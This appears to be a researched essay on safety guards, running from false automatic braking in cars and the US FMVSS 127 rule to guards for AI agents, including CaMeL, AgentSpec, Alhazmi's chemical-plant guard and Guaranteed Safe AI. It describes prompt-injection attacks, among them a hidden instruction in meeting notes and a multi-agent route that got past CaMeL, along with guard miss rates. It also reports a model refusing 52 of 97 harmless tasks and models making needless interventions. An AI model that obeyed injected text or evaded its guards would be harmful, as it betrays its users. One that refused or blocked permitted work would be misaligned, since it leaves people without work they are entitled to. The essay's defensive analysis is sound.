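Whether needless braking causes a crash depends largely on how long it lasts, so a system that quickly detects a false alarm and releases the brakes is much less dangerous than one that brakes to a stop. Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. Both cars can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes to a standstill, the rear car hits it with a difference in speed of about 43 km/h. If the front car brakes hard for only one second and then holds its lower speed, the gap shrinks by about 12 metres and the cars don't touch.

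The most detailed public figures here concern Honda. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Honda cars that braked with no apparent cause (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022). In April 2024, it added more model years and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2024). Carrier Management (2024) gives the number of vehicles and complaints at the time of the upgrade.

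| | February 2022 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 1,732,000 | About 3 million |
| Complaints | 278 | 2,876 |
| Complaints per 10,000 vehicles | 1.6 | About 9.6 |
| Crashes reported | 6 | 47 |
| Incidents with injuries | 6 | 93 |

Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* gives lower figures of 1,294 complaints, 31 crashes and 50 reports of injury. These seem to be the reports made directly to NHTSA, while the larger totals presumably include those made to Honda.

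The complaint rate rose sixfold, but needless braking may have increased less, because the cars had been on the road for two more years and news of the investigation probably prompted some owners to complain. NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall, so the upgrade shows that the agency took the problem seriously but does not establish a defect. A second investigation of unintended braking in Hondas grew to cover about 295,125 vehicles from model years 2019 to 2023, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA expands investigation into Honda vehicles over inadvertent automatic emergency braking systems*.

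In other cases, NHTSA says, manufacturers have recalled vehicles because unexpected braking could lead to a rear-end collision. The agency says it has also opened several investigations of false braking.

None of these figures gives a rate of false alarms per mile. Complaints leave out false alarms that drivers didn't report, and may include cases where the car braked for a real hazard the driver hadn't seen. Calculating a rate would require knowing how far the cars had driven with AEB on, how often it had activated, and which activations were unnecessary. NHTSA concluded in 2024 that there was too little data to quantify how often false alarms happen.

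AEB very probably prevents far more crashes than it causes, though the comparison is rough. In 2019, police recorded nearly 2.2 million crashes in which a light vehicle struck the vehicle ahead. If these were spread evenly across about 250 million light vehicles, 3 million cars would account for about 26,000 a year. A brake that prevented half of those would prevent about 13,000. Needless braking would have to cause more than 270 times the 47 reported crashes to cancel one year of that benefit. The estimate assumes that Honda's brake works about as well as the average one and that the crashes are equally severe, but the margin is wide enough to allow for considerable error in both assumptions.

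Needless braking should still be reduced where possible. Better sensors or software might prevent many of those 47 crashes without giving up any of the 13,000.

### What the US rule requires

NHTSA's 2024 rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, is much stricter than the manufacturers' voluntary commitment, whose tests went no faster than 40 km/h. AEB must operate for vehicles ahead at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h. In track tests, the car must avoid touching a dummy vehicle when approaching at up to 80 km/h without the driver braking, or up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. It must also avoid a pedestrian mannequin in both daylight and darkness.

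A car has to pass every run. Manufacturers had asked for a pass mark of five runs out of seven, but NHTSA considered any failure in ideal conditions unacceptable. Even so, passing shows only basic competence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a car that completes seven runs without contact has an even chance of completing another seven without contact.

The rule also bans any control whose sole purpose is to switch AEB off, except in police vehicles. A manufacturer may still disable AEB in a mode such as towing if it would be unsafe there. F-16 pilots can turn off Auto GCAS, so its designers had to keep false alarms rare. Car owners would have no such switch, so pressure to reduce false alarms has to come from complaints, sales and the regulator.

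#### Two tests for false braking

In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those that cover trenches at roadworks. The plate is 25 millimetres thick and safe to drive over, but some sensors have mistaken such plates for obstacles. In the other test, the car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles in the neighbouring lanes, 4.5 metres apart.

In both tests, the driver releases the accelerator at the collision warning or 2.1 seconds before reaching the objects, whichever comes first. In some runs the driver also brakes 1.1 seconds before reaching them. AEB fails if it adds more than 0.25 g of braking.

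Consumer Reports wanted the limit to be zero, because passengers can feel a deceleration of 0.25 g, which slows a car by almost 9 km/h in one second. NHTSA replied that smaller decelerations are hard to distinguish from the effects of wind and tyre friction and are unlikely to cause a crash.

ASC, a suppliers' group, objected that manufacturers could program a car to pass any specific test. NHTSA acknowledged that its two tests are "by no means comprehensive" but kept them as a minimum. The tests should stop two known faults from coming back, but they provide very little evidence about how often a car will brake needlessly in a year of driving, because they include no bridges, curves or cardboard boxes.

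NHTSA had also considered making cars record data whenever AEB cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. The NTSB supported recording because investigators otherwise struggle to tell whether AEB was active in a crash. Volkswagen objected that judging an activation would usually require camera images, which most cars could not store. Bosch also pointed to the limits of data recorders. NHTSA left the requirement out and said it might consider wider changes to crash recorders later.

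Volkswagen was probably right that speed and brake data alone would not show which activations were false. But the data would have let investigators count hard activations and compare the count with mileage. They could then have examined a sample of those activations in detail instead of relying on complaints.

#### The dispute over false alarms

Manufacturers argued that the rule would cause more needless braking. Honda warned that at the higher test speeds, cars would have to brake before their sensors had reliably recognised what was ahead. Toyota pointed out that no system can predict what the driver in front intends to do. Volkswagen expected cars to brake for pedestrians who would have changed course on their own. The manufacturers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, presented a simulation in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction and the car had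 to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid them, faster than a human driver behind it could react.

In its November 2024 reply, NHTSA called these objections largely speculative. The manufacturers had explained how false alarms might arise but had not shown that the rule would increase them. NHTSA also noted that a car receives more information as it approaches an object, and that additional sensors can help.

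Some manufacturers proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that this would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death a year among pedestrians alone. The change would also do little to delay braking, because a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared covers only about half a metre while slowing from 10 km/h to a stop. A car travelling at 80 km/h could therefore start braking only 0.02 seconds later.

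The high test speeds and the need to pass every run matter much more. In NHTSA's own tests of three cars, brake timing varied by at least 0.15 seconds. To pass every time, a manufacturer has to set the brake to act early enough to allow for that variation, so on most runs the car will brake sooner than necessary.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, with benefits 17 to 21 times its costs. But its cost-benefit analysis assumed that false alarms would be as common as in existing cars, which the manufacturers disputed. The benefits still leave a large margin for error. If a life is valued at $11.6 million, the government's figure, extra false alarms from each year's new vehicles would have to do as much harm as roughly 500 to 630 deaths to cancel the net benefit. The complaint record contains no evidence of harm on that scale.

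The two sides also disagreed about who should deal with false alarms. The Alliance compared them to injuries from early airbags, which inflated with too much force. NHTSA had solved that problem by changing its rule, and the Alliance thought it unfair to handle needless braking through recalls instead. NHTSA answered that the force was inherent in the old airbags, whereas needless braking is an engineering failure, more like an airbag inflator that bursts.

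NHTSA's comparison applies to a radar that mistakes a steel plate for a car, but not to a system that correctly detects a stopped car and brakes while the driver could still swerve, because at high speed the system must brake that early to meet the no-contact requirement. NHTSA doubted that braking before the driver's last chance to swerve matters much, since a last-moment swerve needs a free lane and a skilled driver.

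#### The rule in late 2026

Manufacturers originally had until 1 September 2029 to comply. The Alliance petitioned a federal appeals court to review the rule, and in January 2025 NHTSA postponed the effective date of some amendments (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2025). In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown described manufacturers as still "in limbo" in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

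On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from 2029 to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents this as an extension, but the proposal is open for public comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts it.

The proposal partly reverses NHTSA's earlier view of the technology. In 2024, the agency pointed out that one of six cars from model year 2023 had avoided the vehicle ahead at least once in every test condition, though that car succeeded in only two of five runs in the hardest condition. It also cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h, where the share of cars that avoided a stationary target every time rose from 10% to 56% from one model year to the next. NHTSA now says that progress has been slower than expected, and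 that model-year 2025 cars still struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It has also asked for data on false braking, which it had earlier criticized manufacturers for not providing.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group's complaint that the government is meanwhile speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also use automatic braking. If NHTSA's original estimates are right, each year of delay leaves a year's new vehicles without protection that would save about 362 lives. The actual loss would be smaller because many cars will probably meet some of the requirements early.

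### Driverless cars and their own brakes

FMVSS 127 applies to passenger cars in general, so it also matters to developers of driverless cars. Some of its details assume a person at the wheel. For example, a car must warn its driver if AEB stops working properly, but the robotaxi company Zoox pointed out that its vehicles may have no driver's seat. The industry group AVIA suggested sending the warning to the automated driving system or remote staff.

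The crash studies provide little evidence of how much AEB would add to a driverless car. They measure crashes that human drivers failed to avoid, often because of inattention. An automated driver does not get distracted, so AEB may prevent far fewer crashes in a driverless car, without necessarily raising fewer false alarms.

Developers can pair a learned driver with different safety checks. Mobileye's scheme uses three systems, none of which has to be proven, while Bloomfield and Rushby would keep a conventional emergency brake as the last backup. A conventional brake is easier to assure, but the automated driver has to account for it when planning.

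Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car ahead has slowed to 5 metres per second to turn off the road, and the gap is 25 metres. The AI correctly predicts that the other car will be out of the lane in one second, when the gap will still be 10 metres. The driverless car could safely keep its speed.

The emergency brake uses only distance and closing speed. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it has to act when the gap falls to about 14 metres. That happens after 0.7 seconds, just before the lane clears. The car brakes hard for a vehicle that is already leaving the lane, and the driver behind may not expect it.

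The AI can avoid this by driving a little slower than it could. If it reaches the same point at about 67 km/h instead of 72, the other car leaves the lane before the brake reaches its limit. The passengers lose very little time at one junction, but the car has to slow down for every turning vehicle, and in heavy traffic the delays add up. The slower approach also leaves more room if the AI's prediction is wrong.

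A developer could instead let the AI suppress the brake during its own manoeuvres. FMVSS 127 does not specify what AEB must do when a driver steers to avoid a crash, so a manufacturer has some freedom here. But the brake would then depend on the AI's judgement, as it does in Perception Simplex.

A low number of emergency stops can therefore mean that the AI and the brake rarely disagree, or that the AI drives slowly enough to avoid triggering the brake. A developer could tell which by simulating the same trips with and without the brake, letting the AI plan for each case, and comparing journey times as well as stops.

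## Guards for software agents and language models

Guards for cars and aircraft rely on physics. For example, a guard can use a car's speed and braking rate to calculate where the car will stop. No similar calculation can predict whether an AI agent will do harm when it edits files or sends messages. The command that deletes a file looks the same whether the file is a spare copy or the only one, so the guard needs some other way to tell harmless actions from harmful ones.

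The quality of the substitute engineers can find depends on the task. A chemical plant still obeys physics, and engineers have detailed simulators of it. They usually have no simulator that predicts the consequences of an email, but office software has exact records, such as who may read a document or which tickets are refundable. For open-ended work, such as giving advice or running a project, people may not even agree on what counts as harm. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can build a system to tolerate faults only if its safety requirements are clear enough for errors to be recognised.

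### A chemical plant with a simulator

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. In this standard test problem, a reactor, a separator and a product stripper share recycled gas, so a disturbance in one spreads to the others. Conventional controllers adjust the valves every 36 seconds. Interlocks shut the plant down if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C, or if a vessel becomes too full or too empty.

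The language model worked above these controllers. It received a summary of the plant's condition whenever an alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours. It could then change a target such as the production rate, switch on a ready-made control loop, run one of four approved procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. It could not move a valve directly.

A guard checked each proposal in two stages. The first applied fixed limits on the size, timing and number of changes. For changes to targets or control loops, the second stage copied the state of the plant and ran two six-hour simulations, one with the proposed change and one without it. The guard rejected the change if it would

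- cause a shutdown that would not otherwise happen,
- bring a shutdown forward by more than six minutes, or
- leave less than 25 kilopascals or 3 °C to spare, and noticeably less than doing nothing would.

The comparison with doing nothing matters when the plant is already close to a limit. Without that comparison, the guard would reject a change that helped, but not enough. After a rejection, the model could revise its proposal once. If the revision also failed, the plant kept running unchanged.

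The simulator was better than any that a real plant could have, because it started from the exact values of all 50 variables that describe the plant and included the disturbance then under way. Alhazmi chose this so that nobody could blame the remaining failures on poor prediction.

#### What the guard rejected

Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each. With only the basic controllers, the plant shut down in 15 of the 39 runs. Claude Sonnet 5, set to reason at length, prevented all 15 shutdowns. The plant's full conventional control system and a table of nine alarm-response rules each prevented all 15 as well.

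The guard rejected only three proposals in 468 decisions by Claude Sonnet 5, all because a step was slightly too large, and the simulation stage rejected none. When Alhazmi removed the guard, all 39 runs ended the same way. The other configurations had between 10 and 27 rejections each.

A guard that rarely acts may still be worth having, because a good primary system seldom needs it. But three runs with other configurations ended in a shutdown, and the guard prevented none of these shutdowns. In one, the model GLM-5.2 made five changes to a plant that would have recovered without help, and each change passed the check. The model made the last change 9.6 hours into the run, so the six-hour simulation used to check it ended at 15.6 hours, too early to show the shutdown at 16.5 hours, when the stripper ran too low.

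The Simplex designs described earlier avoid this problem, because their check has no time limit. Alhazmi's guard checked only that nothing would go wrong within six hours, so a series of acceptable changes could lead to a shutdown that always lay just beyond the simulation. (The paper is inconsistent about another of the three runs. One passage reports no rejections in any of them, while another reports that the simulation stage rejected two proposals in that run.)

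#### How much caution cost

The language models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which the right decision was to do nothing. Averaged over all of Claude Sonnet 5's runs, the plant also produced about 11% less than it did under the full conventional control system.

The table of nine rules had the same weakness in a larger test without language models. It kept the plant running in 191 of 192 runs, compared with 189 for the full conventional system. But it intervened in 78 of the 135 runs that needed no intervention, and the plant's output was about 4% lower.

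In a preliminary experiment, Alhazmi replaced the accurate simulator with one that left out the current disturbance, and separately added a conservative gate to limit the model's interventions. The table shows the average share of operating time that the plant ran without control passing to a human operator.

| Simulator | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the current disturbance | 1.00 | 0.408 |
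| Leaves it out | 0.845 | 0.395 |

The gate reduced autonomy far more than the poorer simulator did. A share of 0.408 means the plant runs without an operator for less than 20 of 48 hours. But the evidence is thin, because the experiment covered only four scenarios and one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Alhazmi says "an operator handoff" caused the fall to 0.845, so the fall may come from a single run. The figures also don't show how many handovers were needless.

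### Software with exact rules

A guard for an agent that handles email and bank accounts does less calculation and looks up more information. It can't simulate how a recipient will react to a message, but it can check where the instruction to send the message came from, or whether the recipient has permission to read the attachment.

#### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Language models read instructions and data in the same form, as text. Someone can therefore hide an instruction in a web page or email, and an agent that reads it may obey. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The CaMeL design (2025) limits the damage by separating the agent's plan from the data it reads:

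1. A planning model sees the user's request, but not the contents of any email or document. It writes a short program that sets out which tools the agent will use.
2. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts or summarises what the program needs. It has no access to sensitive tools.
3. A conventional interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every use of a tool against security policies.

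Suppose a user asks for a summary of meeting notes that contain a hidden instruction to email the notes to a stranger. The planning model never reads the notes, so the program contains no step that sends that email. The notes could still corrupt data the program uses, such as an address. The policies address this, for example by blocking the program from sending private data to anyone who doesn't have permission to read it.

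CaMeL checks the origin of instructions and data, which ordinary software can record, rather than predicting whether an email will do harm. This check is much easier to assure than a judgement about the email's content.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces the useful work systems do. They tested systems in which one agent delegates to several others, without attacks, on 112 industrial equipment tasks and 97 office, banking and travel tasks. They switched off the security policies, so the losses come mostly from having to set the plan in advance.

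| Model | Equipment tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Office and other tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 67% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 82% | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 64% | 78% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 55% | 76% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64% | 21% | 28% | 13% |

An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds that it needs a second one can open that too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for it. This restriction reduces performance without any alarm, much as a self-driving car loses time when it slows down to avoid triggering its brake. Stronger models generally lose less performance, probably because they write programs that anticipate more cases.

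Claude Fable 5's score on the office tasks has another cause, which is that the model refused 52 of the 97 tasks, although all were harmless. (The count presumably covers several configurations, because the model completed 67 tasks without CaMeL.) Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it recognised features of a well-known prompt-injection test. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its success rate was 91% without CaMeL and 84% with it. The refusals are false alarms from a safeguard the developer trained into the model, and they lowered the score more than the external guard did.

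In separate tests with hidden instructions, CaMeL reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any guard, so on this test CaMeL lowered its task success by about 13 percentage points for no measured gain. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and a real attacker can keep changing the wording until something works. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence about new ones, while CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the wording.

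The guarantee depends on the design covering every route by which text can become an instruction. The 0.2% of attacks that still succeeded used a route that CaMeL's designers had not dealt with, because they considered only a single agent. One agent correctly treated a web page as data, then included its text in a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this route by sending instructions and data separately. No attack then succeeded, but success on the equipment tasks fell by another three percentage points on average. They acknowledge that the interpreter can still miss some indirect influences of untrusted data, so the guarantee is weaker for the current software than for the design.

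#### Checking one action at a time

A guard can instead check each action just before it happens, leaving the agent free to plan. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the guard checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the language model reconsider.

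Wang and colleagues tested a guard on a simulated household robot. Without the guard, the robot carried out many hazardous instructions, including 79% of those that would break something. The guard stopped it from carrying out any hazardous instructions, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Such losses can come from rules like the one that stops the robot from pouring water unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The rule keeps the robot from ruining a laptop, but also from filling a fish tank that nobody thought to list. The list is a conservative model, like the emergency brake that stops for any obstruction.

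They also tested rules for an agent that writes and runs programs. The rules flagged 333 programs, of which the researchers judged 58 (17%) harmless. These included all 24 programs flagged for unsafe deserialisation. Deserialisation means turning stored data back into live objects, which is dangerous if the data comes from a stranger, but here the data was part of the program. Every request in the test was deliberately risky. In ordinary programming, where almost every request is harmless, false alarms would probably make up a much larger share of the flagged programs.

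#### When a guard helps the agent finish

Blocking an action can also increase the number of tasks an agent completes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline's customer-service agent in a standard benchmark. The airline's software carries out any properly formatted request, even one that company policy forbids, so an agent could cancel a non-refundable booking, receive no error message and report success. Such silent violations made up 78% of the observed failures of the cheaper agent they tested.

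They added four short programs that look up the relevant records before the agent changes anything. If a change would break a rule, the program blocks it and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials showed almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

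The checks raised success because breaking a rule would have made the agent fail anyway. CaMeL restricts every plan, while these checks act only when an action seems to break a rule. The gain depends on the software allowing actions that break the rules. In a similar test with a retailer whose software already enforced most of its own rules, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. Much of the drop came from an error that made one of the checks block corrected requests.

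Reddy and colleagues also counted how often each of five candidate rules, including the four from the main test, was right. They called a block mistaken if the correct solution to the task included the blocked action.

| Rule | Blocks | Correct | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Respect baggage allowances | 42 | 2 | 40 |
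| Respect limits on basic economy tickets | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

All five rules always give the same answer for the same request and records, but the baggage rule still produced 40 mistaken blocks. The software may have followed that rule exactly as written, so proving that the code matched the rule might not have prevented any of them.

Rules can also fail to cover a hazard. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a rule-based guard for agents that delegate work to each other. In its tests on 609 combinations of a task and an attack, 18 attacks succeeded despite the guard, four of them because the policy did not forbid a particular combination of actions. Having a language model write the rules saves effort but doesn't solve this problem. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the household robot, nearly 96% of the actions the rules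 flagged were hazardous, but the rules flagged only 71% of the hazards.

### Learned guards

A lookup can't be used to check whether a message is threatening or a medical answer is misleading. For these checks, developers train a classifier or use a second language model to evaluate what the agent is about to do.

Such guards need not interfere much with an agent's work. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compares several guards on 24 harmless tasks. The agent completed 20 without a guard, 20 with fixed rules, 20 with a language model as judge and 22 with a learned guard plus rules. The difference of two tasks could easily be chance, but none of the guards clearly reduced the number of tasks completed.

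Other guards perform much worse. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a detector for hidden instructions cut GPT-4o's success on tasks under attack from 61% to 32%. A defence that repeated the prompt raised it to 70%.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compares guards that judge whether an agent's action complies with a written policy. One guard blocked few permitted actions but missed more violations. Another blocked many permitted actions and still did not catch the most violations. The guard trained specially for the test missed about 8% of violations, compared with the roughly 13% to 15% committed by an agent that had the policy and policed itself.

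An 8% miss rate would be far too high for a last line of defence, but a lower rate alone would not provide assurance. As with other learned components, a good test record doesn't show how the classifier will handle the next message, especially if an attacker wrote it to fool the classifier. Developers can read the few lines of code in the airline's cancellation rule and see that no wording of the request will change the result, provided the records are correct.

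A learned guard is easier to justify in the middle layer described earlier, with exact rules as a backup. It can catch some harms for which nobody can write a rule. If it fails, the rules still apply to the harms they cover, but there is no backup for harms that only the learned guard can recognise.

### A gatekeeper with a model of the world

Some researchers want to extend assured guards to AI systems of almost any kind. In a 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general design. As Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, summarise it, the design has three parts:

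- a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of an action,
- a *safety specification*, which defines unacceptable states of the world, and
- a *verifier*, which checks whether an action or a whole strategy would violate the specification.

The emergency brake has simple versions of all three. Its world model is the local model plus the physics of braking, its specification is "no collision", and its verifier compares two distances. The proposal would build all three for actions whose consequences depend on markets, software and human behaviour.

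#### Bounding the probability of harm

Nobody has a single correct theory of such a world. Bengio and colleagues therefore let the guard consider many theories at once and give each a weight according to how well it fits the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a theory after seeing some data is proportional to

(its weight beforehand) × (the probability it gave to the data).

To check an action, the guard multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm that theory predicts. The theory with the largest product is the *cautious theory*. If it predicts a probability of harm above a chosen limit, the guard rejects the action.

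Suppose there are three theories and the limit is 10%:

| Theory | Predicted harm | Weight with little data | Weight × harm | Weight with more data | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| B | 50% | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.0045 |
| C | 100% | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |

With little data, B is the cautious theory. It predicts a 50% chance of harm, so the guard rejects the action. If A is true, this is a false alarm. The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is 6.4%, so a guard that used the average would allow the action. With more data, A becomes the cautious theory, the estimate falls to 1%, and the guard allows the action. The method's caution comes from a lack of data, so more data can reduce it.

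Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough independent observations, the cautious theory's prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. But the general proof doesn't establish how many are enough. In the example, if C is true, harm is certain, so the early estimate of 50% is too low.

The guard could avoid that risk by always using the most pessimistic theory, and would then never underestimate the harm, provided that the true theory is on the list. But it would also reject any action that would end badly under even one far-fetched theory. A second version of the result allows for observations that depend on one another, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. That bound holds only with a certain probability, and raising the probability generally loosens the bound, which means more false alarms.

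Several assumptions behind the proof are hard to meet outside a toy problem. The theories the guard considers have to include the true one, or one close to it. Someone has to supply data that carry information about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. A computer also has to approximate the weights of an enormous number of theories. If it learns to do this with a neural network, engineers have to assure that network as well. And if the guard relies on recorded harm, a capable agent might find situations where harm goes unrecorded. Bengio and colleagues discuss this last danger and present the work as a step towards a practical guard.

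#### What became of the British programme

One attempt to build a gatekeeper was *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The plan was to develop the mathematics for world models and specifications, pay a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning, and test the resulting gatekeeper on problems such as balancing an electricity grid. Another aim was to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

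ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team. ARIA later abandoned a planned second round of funding for physical applications. It had hoped to show a safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false.

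In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become "less likely". The programme now builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to write mathematical models and proofs, and applies them first to cybersecurity. As of November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight such projects with £22 million between them, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

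The revised plan is closer to traditional guard engineering. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a small, trusted program can check it, so the AI that finds the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy. Ammann still includes controllers with a runtime monitor and a backup (the Simplex pattern), as well as monitors that check whether the world still behaves as the model predicts. One form of specification in the plan limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, much as Alhazmi's guard did in the chemical plant.

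#### Are such guarantees speculative?

Bloomfield and Rushby mention Guaranteed Safe AI only briefly and call the proposals "speculative". They discuss the proposals under fault avoidance, the strategy of building a system so carefully that it contains no serious faults. This strategy requires a thorough understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present.

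A defender could reply that a gatekeeper is a form of fault tolerance. It checks what the AI proposes and blocks what it can't show to be safe, so nobody has to understand the AI itself. This is a fair answer to the objection about opaque components, but it moves the difficulty to the world model. A model written by hand will leave out most of what matters in an open-ended task, while one learned by a machine has the same opacity as the AI.

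Ammann's plan suggests another reply, which is that proofs about software have been rare mainly because they took experts so long, and AI can do much of that work. The seL4 microkernel, a verified operating-system core, had already shown that such proofs can matter in practice. It withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that guarantees are possible for software with a precise specification, but it doesn't show that anyone can specify harm for a general-purpose assistant. Ammann expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, people will increasingly have to place their trust in the specifications and assumptions.

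Even in narrower uses, people can overlook harms that arise outside the system itself. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an analysis of two AI systems, one that monitors prescriptions and one that recognises faces in criminal cases. In both, the analysts found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and institutions used the results. A verifier that checked only the software's output against a specification would also have missed these hazards.

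Bloomfield and Rushby also argued in 2024 that language models lack world models. Many researchers dispute this, and the claim has become outdated as the models have improved. In Alhazmi's plant, Claude Sonnet 5 named a correct cause at least once in each of the 15 runs that would otherwise have ended in a shutdown. That is hard to explain if the model had no usable representation of how the plant works, although it does not establish what the model represents internally. The model reached a correct diagnosis and kept to it in only 22 of all 39 runs. A guard needs a world model that engineers can inspect and whose errors they can bound, and even a good internal representation in a language model does not yet meet that requirement.
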